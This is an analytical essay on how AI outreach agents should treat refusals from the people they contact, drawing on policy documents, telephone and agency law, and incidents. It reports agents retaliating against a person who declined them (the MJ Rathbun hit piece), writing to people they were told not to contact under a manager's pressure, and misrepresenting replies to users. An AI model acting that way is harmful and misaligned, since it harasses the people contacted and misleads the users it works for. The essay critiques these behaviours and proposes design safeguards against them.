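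N.E.K.O takes a cruder approach. It treats every declined game as "not now" and waits longer before asking again. That may be reasonable for a game the person can ignore, but a stranger who wants an agent to stop writing would still get another email, only later.

GAIA relies on the kind of instruction that failed in some of Voroshilov's runs. The effect of Miru's approach is harder to predict, because a note that someone responded coolly could lead the model to leave that person alone or to try a warmer message. Feng and colleagues found no code that would show the note to the person it describes, who might therefore have no way to correct it.

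Another project, an add-on called dylan-heartbeat, normally sends whatever the model writes to the person's phone unless the model produces a specific marker to stay silent. If the model wrote a paragraph explaining why it should leave the person alone, that person would probably receive it. A safer program would send a message only if the model had expressly chosen to send one.

Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they can't say how often these arrangements fail. These programs contact their own users, but one woman Feng's team interviewed had connected her AI companion to email so that it could write to pen pals, and she deliberately set it up so that she wouldn't have to read the letters. If a pen pal had asked the companion to stop, she might never have known.

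The interviews also suggest that people tend to add firm limits after something goes wrong. One participant gave her agent read-only access to files after it had altered some of them and broken its messaging connection. With an outreach agent, the first failure often affects a stranger who can't change the agent's permissions. Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as configured rules instead of relying on prompts.

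### When the model decides how to take a refusal

Different models can respond very differently to the same refusal. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated person disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots and then declined outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first. The least persistent kept recommending it after an average of 0.01 refusals, and the most persistent after an average of 9.94. In all five pairs of successive versions, the newer one persisted less. Persistence may save a life in such conversations, and Nepal and colleagues leave open how much is right. For an outreach agent, this means that replacing one model with another could change how the agent responds to a refusal, even if the developer changes nothing else.

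An agent can also respond to a refusal by attacking the person who gave it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because Matplotlib requires every change to involve a human who understands it. His post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes how the agent then researched his work and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Willison (2026) notes on his blog that the agent replied to the closed request with a link to its post. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

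It is less clear who was responsible. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that Shambaugh believed the agent had acted alone but couldn't prove it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent later came forward anonymously and said he had neither ordered nor read the post. The file that defined the agent's personality included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". These may have been meant for technical arguments, and nobody has shown that they caused the attack, but they are poor instructions for an agent that strangers will sometimes refuse.

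Shambaugh's refusal was easy to interpret. It rested on a condition the agent couldn't meet by itself, so the agent could have told its user and stopped. A blocklist for further code requests to Matplotlib wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the agent published the attack on its own website. After a refusal, the limits on an agent therefore need to cover everything it can do to or about that person, including public posts.

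### From reply to stored refusal

The software should hold all messages to a person as soon as their reply arrives, before anyone has interpreted it. Suppose the flood researcher declines on Monday evening and the agent has a reminder scheduled for Tuesday morning. Without the hold, the reminder may go out before the agent has read her refusal.

Fixed rules can handle signals that need no interpretation, such as a one-click unsubscribe request or a text that says only "stop". For anything else, a language model can record the kind of reply, what it covers, and when, if ever, the sender may contact the researcher again, and quote the words that support its reading. The quotes make mistakes easier to see. If the model records "interested" and its only evidence is "How kind of you to think of me!", a reviewer will quickly notice that the researcher never said yes.

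The stored record might look like this for two of her possible replies:

| What the record holds | "Not now, I'm swamped" | "Not now, I'm swamped until my grant goes in on 14 February" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Bare excuse | Deferral with a date |
| What it covers | The June talk, on every channel, even if the date moves | The same |
| Messages still allowed about the talk | None, after a brief thank-you | One, from 15 February |
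| When the block ends | Never for this talk | On 15 February, for one message only |
| Other events | One invitation to next year's conference | The same |
| Evidence | Her full reply, and which model or person read it | The same |

A block's expiry date should come from something the recipient said or from a rule about that kind of refusal, not from a default setting in the software. When that date passes, the software should lift the block without deleting the record. Otherwise the agent could send its one permitted message in February, lose the history, and treat the researcher as a new contact in March.

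An agent's general memory is a bad place to keep a record of refusals. Feng and colleagues describe a memory component called Ombre Brain, in which memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. A calm one-line refusal from a stranger could be among the first to fade. The record belongs in a separate database where the agent can read and add entries but can't delete or weaken them.

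### Checking before every send

The software should check the record of refusals immediately before sending a message, because a refusal may arrive after the agent has chosen the recipient and written the email. Every way the agent can contact the recipient has to go through the same check. If the agent also has the password to a separate email account, or can open a new one, it can bypass the check.

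The check should block the message if it can't find or read the record. In Voroshilov's pilot runs, the simulated database ignored misspelled field names, so a search meant to filter the contacts returned all 415, and the agent proceeded as if the filter had worked. In a real outreach system, a similar mistake could leave people who refused on the mailing list.

Duplicate records cause a less noticeable failure. Even without pressure, one to five recipients in each of Voroshilov's runs had a second record that contradicted the first about their consent or investor status. The researcher may appear once under her university address and again under a personal one. If the software can match the two records, it should apply the stricter one to both addresses. If it only suspects a match, a person should decide.

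The scope of a refusal is harder to enforce than a block on an address. Code can easily check whether an email is going to the researcher, but not whether "a panel on river risk" is the June talk under another name. If a model judges that, the agent again depends on an interpretation that may suit its goal. A simpler solution is to have the user create each event in the system and give it a fixed number, which the agent must attach to every invitation. The agent couldn't invent a new event to get around a refusal. If a message has no clear event, the software should hold it when the recipient has declined before.

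The same record should also limit the agent's searches. If the researcher doesn't appear among the possible speakers for June, the agent has less reason to keep trying. It should still see that she has declined, or it may conclude she is missing from the database and look for her address elsewhere.

### When should a person decide?

A person should review a reply when the model is unsure how to read it, when two models disagree about it, or when sending a message would depend on a generous interpretation of what the recipient said. The reviewer needs the recipient's original words and the earlier exchange as well as the proposed email. In Voroshilov's study, every email the agent sent was well written and accurate, so someone who checked only the emails would have missed that many went to the wrong people. If nobody reviews the case in time, the agent should not send the message.

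In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people send firm refusals in ordinary polite language, and the model misreads 5% of them (50) as provisional. Under pressure, the agent also ignores 20% of the 950 it read correctly (190). If it writes again to everyone whose refusal it misread or ignored, it will contact 240 people who wanted it to stop.

Halving the misreadings with a better model reduces the total only to 220, because the agent still ignores a fifth of the refusals it understood. A reliable check before sending reduces it to 50, even with the original model. If a person then correctly reviews the 100 least certain readings, and those include 40 of the 50 mistakes, 10 people receive an unwanted message. A developer with limited time should probably build the check first. After that, almost all the remaining harm comes from misreading, which enforcement can't remove.

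This design will also preserve some refusals that the model recorded by mistake. If the model records the researcher's interest as a firm refusal, the check will keep the organiser from writing to her. Reviewers can find the most obvious of these errors by rereading a sample of stored replies, without messaging anyone again. If the researcher writes again and asks about the talk, a person can correct the record.

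Developers should also count the messages that the check blocks, since recipients never see them and a count of complaints would miss them. If the number rises after a change of model or a new instruction from the user, the agent has become more likely to try to write to people who refused, and developers can find out why before a gap in the check lets such a message through.

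## Can the user order another attempt?

The flood researcher replied, "Not now, I'm swamped." The agent recorded this as a bare excuse and stopped asking her about June. Then the conference organiser typed, "Try her again." The agent works for him, and the researcher is a stranger to them both, but he can't reverse her decision to decline the invitation.

What the agent should do depends on why he wants another attempt.

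| What the organiser says | What it shows about her | What the agent can check | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She phoned me and asked for the details" | She now wants to know more | His call log or calendar, if it has access, and how specific his account is | Send the details once and mention the call |
| "She always says that" | Possibly how she usually behaves | Their earlier emails | Leave her alone unless the emails support him |
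| "Keep at it until she agrees" | Nothing | Nothing | Decline, and tell him so |

If the user says only "Try her again", that fits none of these rows, and he may not know that she has replied. The agent should tell him what she wrote and ask whether it has missed anything. It shouldn't ask "Has she phoned you?", because that would tell him which answer gets the email sent.

### When the user has new information

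If the researcher did phone, her request is more recent than her refusal, and the agent should act on it. Often the agent can't confirm the call. In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company accepts that Claude usually can't verify what users tell it, but says that an unverified reason can still make an innocent explanation more likely, and that a user who gives a false reason takes on at least part of the responsibility for any harm.

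The agent can also mention the call in the email, so that the recipient would notice if the organiser had made it up: "You asked about the session when you phoned on Tuesday, so here are the details." An organiser who knows the email will mention the call has a good reason not to invent one. The email should give the recipient the details she asked for, without a deadline or a series of reminders.

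If she had written "please don't write again", the agent should need more than the organiser's word, because a false report would lead it to contact someone who had expressly told it not to. In that case the organiser can send the details himself, since she phoned him.

### When the user reads her reply differently

The organiser has never met the researcher, so he can't be speaking from experience of her when he says "She always says that." He may mean that academics always say they are busy, which the agent already knew.

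A user who has worked with her for ten years deserves more attention, but perhaps less than he expects. Suppose the agent puts the chance that her refusal is provisional at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and that users say "She always says that" about 80% of provisional refusals and 40% of firm ones, because people who want a yes tend to expect one. His remark then doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or about 46%, which is still well below the 80% threshold in the earlier example. To raise 30% to 80%, users would have to make the remark more than nine times as often about provisional refusals as about firm ones.

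Old emails could provide evidence that strong. For example, she may have declined the last two conferences in the same words, then accepted happily when he asked again. The agent should look at how she came to accept. If she wrote back on her own a few weeks later, she will probably do so again, and nobody needs to email her. If she gave in at the third request, the emails mainly show that repeated requests can wear her down.

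### When the user wants to ignore her reply

If the organiser tells the agent to "keep at it until she agrees", the agent should refuse. The instruction shows only how much the organiser wants her to come, and it leaves her no way to end the exchange except by saying yes.

The agent can reasonably trust the organiser less afterwards. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, and says Claude may stay wary even if he then claims to be joking. Far less is at stake in a conference invitation, but the agent has some reason to doubt the organiser if he says he remembers a phone call from the researcher two minutes after the agent has refused to try again.

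### What do AI developers' documents say about recipients?

Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators and users. The researcher is not a principal, but Claude should still give weight to her interests. The constitution gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests.

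Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside an email, including her reply, as information rather than commands. This helps protect users from strangers who try to take over an agent by emailing it orders. Read literally, the rule also means that Claude doesn't have to obey "please don't write again". But obeying a refusal means doing less, so it carries little of that danger. Similarly, when text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude can be less suspicious of it if following it would make Claude more cautious. The same reasoning supports obeying a recipient who asks an agent to stop.

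The constitution also limits what a user can decide. Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' choices about matters "within their own life and purview", and the researcher's time isn't within the organiser's purview. Where a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Claude should act like a contractor who "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The constitution's passages on third parties are less specific than a building code, though, and don't set a limit on the number of messages or cover someone who has already declined.

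Anthropic leaves such gaps partly on purpose, because it generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules. It makes an exception where judgment may not be robust enough, or where people would have an incentive to manipulate an AI that lacked a firm commitment. Repeated contact seems to fit that exception. A user who wants a yes has a reason to argue that a refusal is provisional, and in Voroshilov's experiment a manager's complaints were enough to make an agent write to people it wasn't allowed to contact.

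Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to the people and companies that use Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The policy bans harassment, spam and abusive debt collection, but doesn't define when following up becomes harassment. One more polite email to the researcher probably wouldn't break these rules, but twenty might. The policy is clearer about evasion, and prohibits fake personas that mislead people about who is behind a message, so the organiser couldn't have Claude approach her again under an invented name. It also prohibits getting around other services' guardrails, which may cover using a new address to avoid a block.

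Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page that predates the current policy, lists coordinated "harassment campaigns across multiple platforms or accounts" as an example of misuse by agents. Its examples don't include continuing to contact one person who has said no.

OpenAI's comparable document, the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, aims to prevent "serious harm to users or others". The researcher is one of those others, but a second conference invitation is hardly serious harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. When instructions leave gaps, OpenAI expects an agent to fill them in while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". That gives an agent a reason not to send a second email on its own initiative, but it helps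 less once the user has filled the gap himself by saying "Try her again". Neither principle settles how often a model may write to someone who has declined.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend, so a company that runs an outreach service shouldn't rely on the documents alone. Because Anthropic lets operators restrict what users can change, the operator can forbid further attempts after a refusal and prevent the organiser from lifting the ban. But an operator could also tell Claude to follow up after every first no. Anthropic asks Claude to follow unusual operator instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason and the potential for harm is low, and a sales company could easily claim that its instruction meets both conditions.

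### What may a human go-between refuse to do?

People who act for others often have duties that a client can't cancel. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer generally may not discuss a case with someone who has their own lawyer for it, unless that lawyer agrees. The first lawyer's client can't waive this rule, and neither can the other person by agreeing to talk, though the two clients may still talk to each other directly. The bar's rule on solicitation also applies even if a client wants the lawyer to persist.

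The rule about represented people restricts the lawyer more than the client because a lawyer could use professional skill to talk an unadvised person into something. An outreach agent's advantage is different, since it can keep asking indefinitely. That supports a similar arrangement, in which the agent stops but the organiser himself may still write to the researcher.

A court's no-contact order, which a judge may impose after stalking or domestic violence, commonly forbids indirect as well as direct contact, including messages passed through friends or relatives. A person under such an order can't avoid it by having an agent write for him, since he would still be making contact through the agent.

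In many places, only the court can change the order, even if the protected person gets in touch first. So if the user says "She phoned me and asked for the details", the agent could email the flood researcher but not a former partner protected by an order. Some orders allow exceptions, such as for serving court papers or making arrangements about children. The agent should refer the user to a lawyer rather than try to interpret these exceptions itself.

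An agent usually can't know that an order exists. If it finds out, it should stop drafting and sending messages to the protected person and stop looking for her address. It should also tell the user that a message sent through the agent could breach the order.

### Should the user have the last word?

The strongest reason to defer to the organiser is that he may know things the agent can't. He might have heard from a colleague that the researcher would love to come, or understand that people in her field expect a second invitation. He is also responsible for the message, which goes out in his name, and he would bear any legal or personal consequences. An agent that questions every follow-up would be tiresome to use, and Anthropic warns Claude against both paternalism and unnecessary questions.

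If he thinks the researcher is worth another attempt, he could also write to her himself in three minutes, so the agent's refusal is only a small inconvenience to him. It would still probably limit how many people he pursues. A user turned down by 200 people would need ten hours to write to them all, so he would probably choose a few, whereas an agent would let him pursue all 200.

Who sends the message also matters. Anthropic generally considers harm that Claude causes directly worse than harm that Claude helps someone else cause, and compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. An agent that emails the researcher again is closer to the first locksmith. If it instead helps the organiser word a short note, he decides whether to send it.

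Telling the user to write his own email is unfair to someone who can't easily type and relies on an agent for all correspondence. That user should be able to dictate a message to the researcher and have the agent send it as he worded it. The agent would only transcribe, so he would still have to compose each message. The agent shouldn't turn one dictated message into a series or send it to everyone else who declined.

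The organiser should therefore be able to authorise one more attempt after an unclear refusal if he offers believable information about the researcher. After a clear request to stop, the agent shouldn't resume contact on his word alone. The software can add his reason to the record, with his name and the date. If the researcher later complains, the operator can see who authorised the email and why.

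### Telling the user what she said

The organiser can't make a sensible decision if the agent misreports her answer. If the agent summarises "Not now, I'm swamped" as "no reply yet", he will probably ask for a reminder, which is reasonable after silence. The agent then has an instruction to write again, but only because it gave him false information.

Calling her "a warm lead", a sales term for someone who has shown interest, is misleading in a less obvious way. Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude cover false impressions created through "selective emphasis" or technically true statements, as well as outright lies. So the agent can't justify the term by pointing to her thanks or to the word "now", even though both are in her email.

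The agent should quote the researcher because the organiser may understand her words better than the agent does. If he has met her, he may notice that she is being unusually curt or has mentioned a project he knows about. A label such as "declined" is accurate but would hide such details. Her words also make it harder for him to persuade himself that she was nearly convinced.

Quoting the reply matters even more when one agent supervises others. The agent that reads the researcher's email might report "no commitment yet" to its supervisor, which might then tell the organiser that the discussion is continuing. Each summary is only slightly more hopeful than the last, but the organiser can no longer tell that the researcher declined. Including her exact words with every summary prevents this.

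The agent has to be equally honest about its own decision. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about declining a task, even if it doesn't give its reasons. An agent that won't email the researcher again shouldn't pretend that it has, or leave the task marked "pending". It could write: "She declined on Monday, saying 'Not now, I'm swamped'. I won't ask her about June again, but you can write to her yourself. Shall I invite someone else?"

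## Does a refusal given to one user's agent bind agents acting for others?

Suppose the flood researcher tells the conference organiser's agent to stop writing to her, and it stops. The next day, an agent selling translations contacts her, and so does one that wants her data. Neither has ignored her refusal, because she gave it to a different user's agent. A single company can now supply agents to tens of thousands of users who don't know one another.

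### What happened on iLands

iLands is a US platform that opened to the public on 27 July 2026. Its users create agents with names, personalities and memories. An agent spends tokens, prepaid units of computing, whenever it works, and goes dormant when they run out. Users buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia, but agents can also earn them by selling services, and many looked for customers by email.

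Within weeks, agents were offering journalists and academics services that few had any use for. Koebler lists a $20 fact check, descriptions of what was happening on exposed surveillance cameras, and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. The journalist Ernie Smith writes in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he got more than a dozen offers in three days, all from the same iLands domain. Jeff Sebo had estimated that he got about 40 emails in a week. He told *Nature* more than 50 for its report of 25 September, according to Mint (2026).

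Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and said the company had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but accepted that this did not make them less of a burden. He said iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was reviewing "cross-agent deduplication, rate limits, and stop-contact controls". Koebler confirmed that recipients could now opt out of an individual email or of all iLands mail.

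Tang may well be right that nobody coordinated the emails, since agents that need money and search the same web for people interested in AI will tend to find the same professor. But a company can encourage this behaviour without ordering it. On 9 September, an iLands agent called Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, asking for small paid jobs and the names of other possible customers. Shevlin posted the email on X, where one reader gave Pip a $20 job and another paid it $50, according to Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. In late October, iLands' home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, included Pip among its featured agents and credited "one careful email" with bringing in a reply and a commission. It also praised a songwriting agent for setting up a public shop instead of emailing strangers.

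Mint reports that the company told *Nature* it had anti-spam filters and platform rules, though its co-founder Lijin Chen said these couldn't guarantee good behaviour. A filter that examined each agent separately would have missed much of the problem, because an agent that sends one polite email to one professor doesn't look like a spammer.

### Eighty-one emails and no repeats

iLands had more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing to a particular person, and never writes to her twice. She can expect 81 emails. If she refuses every one, and every agent obeys, she still gets 81, because none of them was going to write again.

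These odds are plausible for someone like Sebo. Forty emails in one week from 81,000 agents is about one for every 2,000 agents, though some agents may have written to him more than once. Most people will get far fewer, since agents choose recipients whose work seems relevant. Using iLands' count of 77,508 active agents on 23 October would change the total only slightly, to 78 emails.

Promises by individual agents don't help much either. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, the software developer Jonas Kgomo recounts that an iLands agent called Christopher offered him a marketing memo and assured him that "no is a complete answer". Another agent promised a different founder that it wouldn't follow up. Even if both agents meant what they wrote, in whatever sense an agent can, other agents would still have been free to write to the same people.

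Unwanted contact is easier to stop when it all comes from one user's agent. ColonistOne, an agent set up by the British developer Jack Parnell, sent 2,150 emails to journalists and researchers between June and September. About 60 people replied, and some told it not to email again, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*. Parnell was responsible for all the emails, so a refusal only had to reach him or his agent.

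### Three answers

**A refusal binds only the user it answered.** This is how people usually treat a no. The researcher declined one organiser's talk, but we can infer almost nothing from that about whether she'd like to hear from a hydrologist who has found an error in her data. It would be unfair to block the hydrologist because the researcher had turned down a clumsy salesman. A broader rule could also harm the researcher, because she can't object to losing messages she never knew about. The weakness of this position is that it allows the 81 emails.

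**A refusal binds everything sent through the same operator.** The operator enables the agents to write to people, may profit from it, and is the only party that can see all 81 emails. The recipient may not know that the senders are different people. Christopher's email ended with a line saying it came from an agent on iLands, and didn't name a user she could refuse. The operator can also stop the emails easily, whereas she has to refuse them one at a time.

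But this argument doesn't apply to every company that carries messages. Telling one Gmail user to stop writing to you shouldn't stop all the others. Cotality's *SPAM compliance in Plezzel* describes a platform that sends emails for Australian estate agencies, with a footer that lets recipients unsubscribe from the named agency. That seems right, because people deal with the agency and may never have heard of Plezzel. Cloudflare's *Suppression lists* describes a similar choice in an email service. A spam complaint normally blocks one sending domain, while a block that the customer adds by hand covers the whole account unless the customer narrows it. The case for an operator-wide refusal is strongest when the operator, like iLands but unlike an ordinary email service, puts its own name on the emails, encourages its agents to find strangers, and lets them choose whom to contact.

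**A refusal binds all agents with a similar purpose.** People are often worn out by a kind of request, whichever company it comes through. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay says he mentioned his database software in an online discussion and then heard from two agents on the same day. One, on iLands, offered research into his competitors. The other, which worked for a separate company called Organ, offered marketing help. Refusing everything from iLands wouldn't have stopped Organ's email. If he didn't want to buy business advice from agents, only a refusal based on purpose would have covered both.

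It is hard to decide what counts as a similar purpose. Marketing help and competitor research are both business services, but a founder might want only one of them. Senders could also relabel what they do. And every agent would have to learn of the refusal, which requires competing companies to share information about the founder.

The table shows how many emails the researcher would get under each rule if all 81,000 agents had the same purpose, she refused each email as soon as it arrived, and each refusal took effect before the next email.

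| How the agents are divided | No binds the user | No binds the operator | No binds the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten operators of equal size | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| A hundred operators of equal size | 81 | 56 | 1 |
| Every user runs an agent independently | 81 | 81 | 1 |

An operator-wide refusal therefore works well if a few large platforms send most of the mail, but badly if people run open-source agents on their own computers, and both kinds of agent already exist.

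Some emails might be welcome, so fewer isn't always better. Suppose she would be glad of 3 of the 81. Under the narrowest rule she gets all three, along with 78 she doesn't want. Stopping everything is better for her unless a welcome email is worth at least 26 times the trouble of an unwanted one. It might be for a freelancer looking for work, but it probably isn't for a professor with too many invitations. An operator can't tell from one declined invitation whether it is for her, and that is a good reason to let her choose.

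### Four hard cases

Each rule gives a plausible answer in some situations and a strange one in others.

| What happens after the refusal | No binds the user | No binds the operator | No binds the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival recruiter's agent writes | Allowed | Blocked on the same platform | Blocked everywhere |
| An old friend's agent writes after a salesman's was refused | Allowed | Blocked on the same platform | Allowed |
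| The refused user sends another of his ten agents | Blocked | Blocked on the same platform | Blocked only for the same purpose |
| The refused user moves to a new platform | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked only for the same purpose |

Suppose one recruiter's agent offers the researcher a job at a consultancy, and she writes "No thanks, I don't want to go into consulting". A rival recruiter's agent wants to offer her a post at a university. It would be absurd to block the second offer, because her reason for refusing the first doesn't apply to it. Blocking it would also benefit the first recruiter by keeping competitors away from her. If she had written "I'm not looking to move", her reason would apply to both offers, though a better job might still change her mind.

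In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over agreements between pairs of them not to cold-call each other's employees. The employees hadn't asked to be left alone, and they lost the chance to hear about better-paid jobs. A list based on candidates' own refusals would be different, but only if it recorded what they had refused. A recruiters' list that recorded every "no thanks" as "not interested in jobs" would do much the same harm as those agreements.

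The case of the old friend is the plainest objection to an operator-wide rule. Suppose he moved abroad years ago and asks his agent to tell her that he'll be in town in June. The week before, she refused a salesman on the same platform and clicked the option that stops everything. She almost certainly didn't have her friend in mind. An operator could make an exception for people she has already corresponded with, but it would need evidence, such as earlier emails between them, because any salesman could claim to be an old friend. Without that evidence, blocking the agent does little harm, since the friend can write to her himself. The hydrologist could do that too. Blocking does more harm to someone who can't write without an agent.

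The case of the user with ten agents is easier. All ten act for the same person, so a refusal given to one should reach the other nine. Dutch AI Agency's *Code-as-promise* applies this principle: a request to stop covers the person who made it, not just her email address, and the agency's agents are supposed to pass it on. The code enforced this rule only for email, partly because software often can't tell that an email address and a social media account belong to the same person.

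If a refusal bound only the agent that received it and not the agent's user, anyone could get around it by creating a new agent. On iLands, creating one costs almost nothing. New agents start with tokens worth roughly three to ten dollars, according to Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026).

What the ten agents must stop still depends on what she refused. If she wrote "Not now, I'm swamped", they need only stop inviting her to the June talk, but if she wrote "please don't write again", they must stop contacting her altogether.

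A refusal should also still bind the user after he changes platforms. If the organiser receives her refusal on one platform and moves to another, he still knows what she said. An operator-wide rule alone would let him avoid the refusal by switching platforms, so it can only supplement the rule that binds the user.

A user who didn't choose the recipient and never saw the refusal is still responsible for what the agent does, because the user created the agent, can switch it off, and gets whatever it earns. Tang's statement that no human had orchestrated the iLands emails suggests that many users are this uninvolved. If a lack of involvement were an excuse, the users who supervised their agents least would have the fewest obligations.

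### What telephone law can teach

US telephone rules include versions of both the narrowest and the broadest answer. When someone asks a telemarketer to stop calling, the request applies to the business the call was for, and that business is liable if the call centre fails to record it. The call centre may still ring the same person the next day for another client. If the client corresponds to an AI agent's user and the call centre to its operator, these company-specific do-not-call lists bind the user.

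Under the rules, a request doesn't normally cover a company's affiliates, such as firms with the same owner, unless the consumer would reasonably expect it to, given how the caller identified itself and what it was selling. If a bank's credit card division calls under the bank's name, the consumer would expect her refusal to apply to the bank's loans division, but not to a travel agency the bank owns.

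Users of iLands aren't affiliates in this sense, because only the platform connects them. But the test is useful because it depends on what the person refusing could see. Someone who gets a dozen emails from one domain, all signed as coming from iLands agents, may reasonably think she is dealing with iLands. The products are evidence against that, since a portrait and a fact check have little in common. An operator that wants each user treated as a separate sender should at least make the users recognisable as such.

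The FCC considered a national do-not-call list in 1992 but chose separate lists for each company. By 2003 the FTC had concluded that these lists protected people poorly, partly because people had to refuse each company separately, the same problem as with the 81 emails. It set up the national do-not-call registry, which lets a person refuse most sales calls at once. The registry doesn't cover charities, political campaigns or survey organisations, so whether it binds a caller depends on the purpose of the call. A federal appeals court upheld the registry in 2004, in *Mainstream Marketing Services v. FTC*, and gave weight to the fact that people choose whether to join.

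That choice limits what the registry can show about agents, because refusing one seller doesn't put a person's number on it. The registry supports giving people a way to refuse a whole class of approaches, but not treating "no thanks" as a refusal of the whole class.

Under one of its exceptions, a company may call a registered customer for up to 18 months after her last purchase, unless she asks that company to stop. An existing relationship therefore overrides a general refusal, but not a specific one. Another exception lets callers ring people they know personally. This would cover the old friend if he made a sales call himself, but it is less clear whether it covers a call from his agent, because the exemption depends on a relationship with the telemarketer who makes the call. It seems reasonable to count the user's personal relationships, since the agent has none of its own.

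British charities had a similar argument. After the death of Olive Cooke, an elderly donor in Bristol, the Fundraising Standards Board found that 99 charities held her details and estimated that they had sent her 466 mailings in one year, an average of fewer than five each. A 2015 review proposed a service that would let people stop all fundraising approaches with one request. Charities objected that this would cut people off from causes they supported. The Fundraising Preference Service, which opened in 2017, asks people to name the charities they want to stop. People can still hear from the charities they like, but someone in Cooke's position would have had to name most of the 99.

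### When does one person's knowledge count as another's?

Under US agency law, a principal (the person represented) is generally treated as knowing what his agent (here, a human representative) knows, if it matters to the agent's work for him. A landlord can't ignore a tenant's notice because his letting agent forgot to mention it. This rule gives principals a reason to choose agents who report back, and stops them from benefiting by staying ignorant. A similar rule for AI agents would mean a user couldn't excuse ignoring a refusal by saying his agent never told him about it.

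The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool, not a legal agent, but the result for a user is probably much the same as if it were one. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a message can count as received once it reaches the system its recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has noticed it. The Act covers business dealings, so it wouldn't apply to every invitation, but it suggests that users are unlikely to be helped much by saying their software never told them about a refusal.

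Applied to ten agents, this means the law treats the organiser as knowing what the researcher told the third one, so he has no excuse when the seventh writes to her. But the law doesn't generally treat each agent as knowing what the principal knows. That may not matter legally, because the organiser is responsible anyway, but it matters in practice because the seventh agent will send the email unless the software instructs it not to.

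ColonistOne is an example of the downward problem. Hindustan Times reports that after one professor wrote to Parnell directly about the agent's emails, the agent emailed the professor to say that this was the wrong way to escalate the matter. It isn't clear whether the professor had asked for the emails to stop. But someone who complains to the user has chosen not to complain to the agent, and the user should make sure the agent stays out of the conversation.

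The law doesn't normally attribute one principal's knowledge to another, unrelated principal. If a salesman and the hydrologist both use iLands, the hydrologist isn't treated as knowing what the researcher told the salesman's agent. Even if one human representative worked for both, the law wouldn't attribute to the hydrologist anything the representative had a duty to keep confidential for the salesman. Attribution therefore supports applying a refusal to all of one user's agents, but not to other users' agents.

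The operator, iLands, has direct knowledge that Sebo is getting 40 emails a week because they all pass through its systems, so no legal doctrine is needed to attribute that knowledge to it. It's uncertain whether the law requires iLands to act, but unlike its users, it can't reasonably claim it didn't know.

All this assumes that somebody can find out who the user is. Kgomo argues that an agent should disclose whose authority it is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach a person who can stop it. A label saying "AI agent" discloses none of this. If the researcher can't tell that two emails came from the same user, she can't notice when he evades her refusal and has to rely on the operator to check.

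### Does it matter if the agents run on the same model?

One could argue that the researcher's refusal applies to the language model, whoever is using it. On this view, if Claude wrote to her on Monday and she said no, it shouldn't send her another email, which may even sound like the first, for a different user on Tuesday.

But the Claude that writes on Tuesday has no record of her reply to the one that wrote on Monday unless someone's software supplies it. The two may also have different users with different reasons for writing. ColonistOne runs on a Claude model, and one of the agents that wrote to Schneier called itself an autonomous Claude instance, with 24 hours to bring a digital wallet from $4.75 to $10. Those two shouldn't be treated as a single sender, any more than two people who use the same word processor should.

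A rule based on the model would also miss agents it should cover. iLands agents can run on models from several companies, and the one that Lider's journalist created picked a DeepSeek model, apparently because it was cheap. If a refusal bound only agents running on the same model, the journalist's agent could avoid the refusals it had received by switching to another. The organiser could run five of his ten agents on GPT, and those five would not be bound by refusals given to the others.

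Knowing which model the agents run on helps predict how many emails she gets. The figure of 81 is an average, and agents on the same model are likely to make similar choices about whom to contact. If one agent decides that a particular flood researcher is the best person to ask, thousands of others given the same task may agree. More of the emails then go to a few people, but sharing a model doesn't make the senders one party. The model's developer can reduce the problem by training it to be more reluctant to write to strangers, which would help people who haven't yet refused anyone.

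### How far should an ordinary no reach?

An ordinary refusal should bind the user whose agent received it, across all his agents and on any platform he moves to. It shouldn't automatically bind other users. If someone tells an organiser's agent "Not now, I'm swamped", a hydrologist's agent should still be able to put the hydrologist's request to that person.

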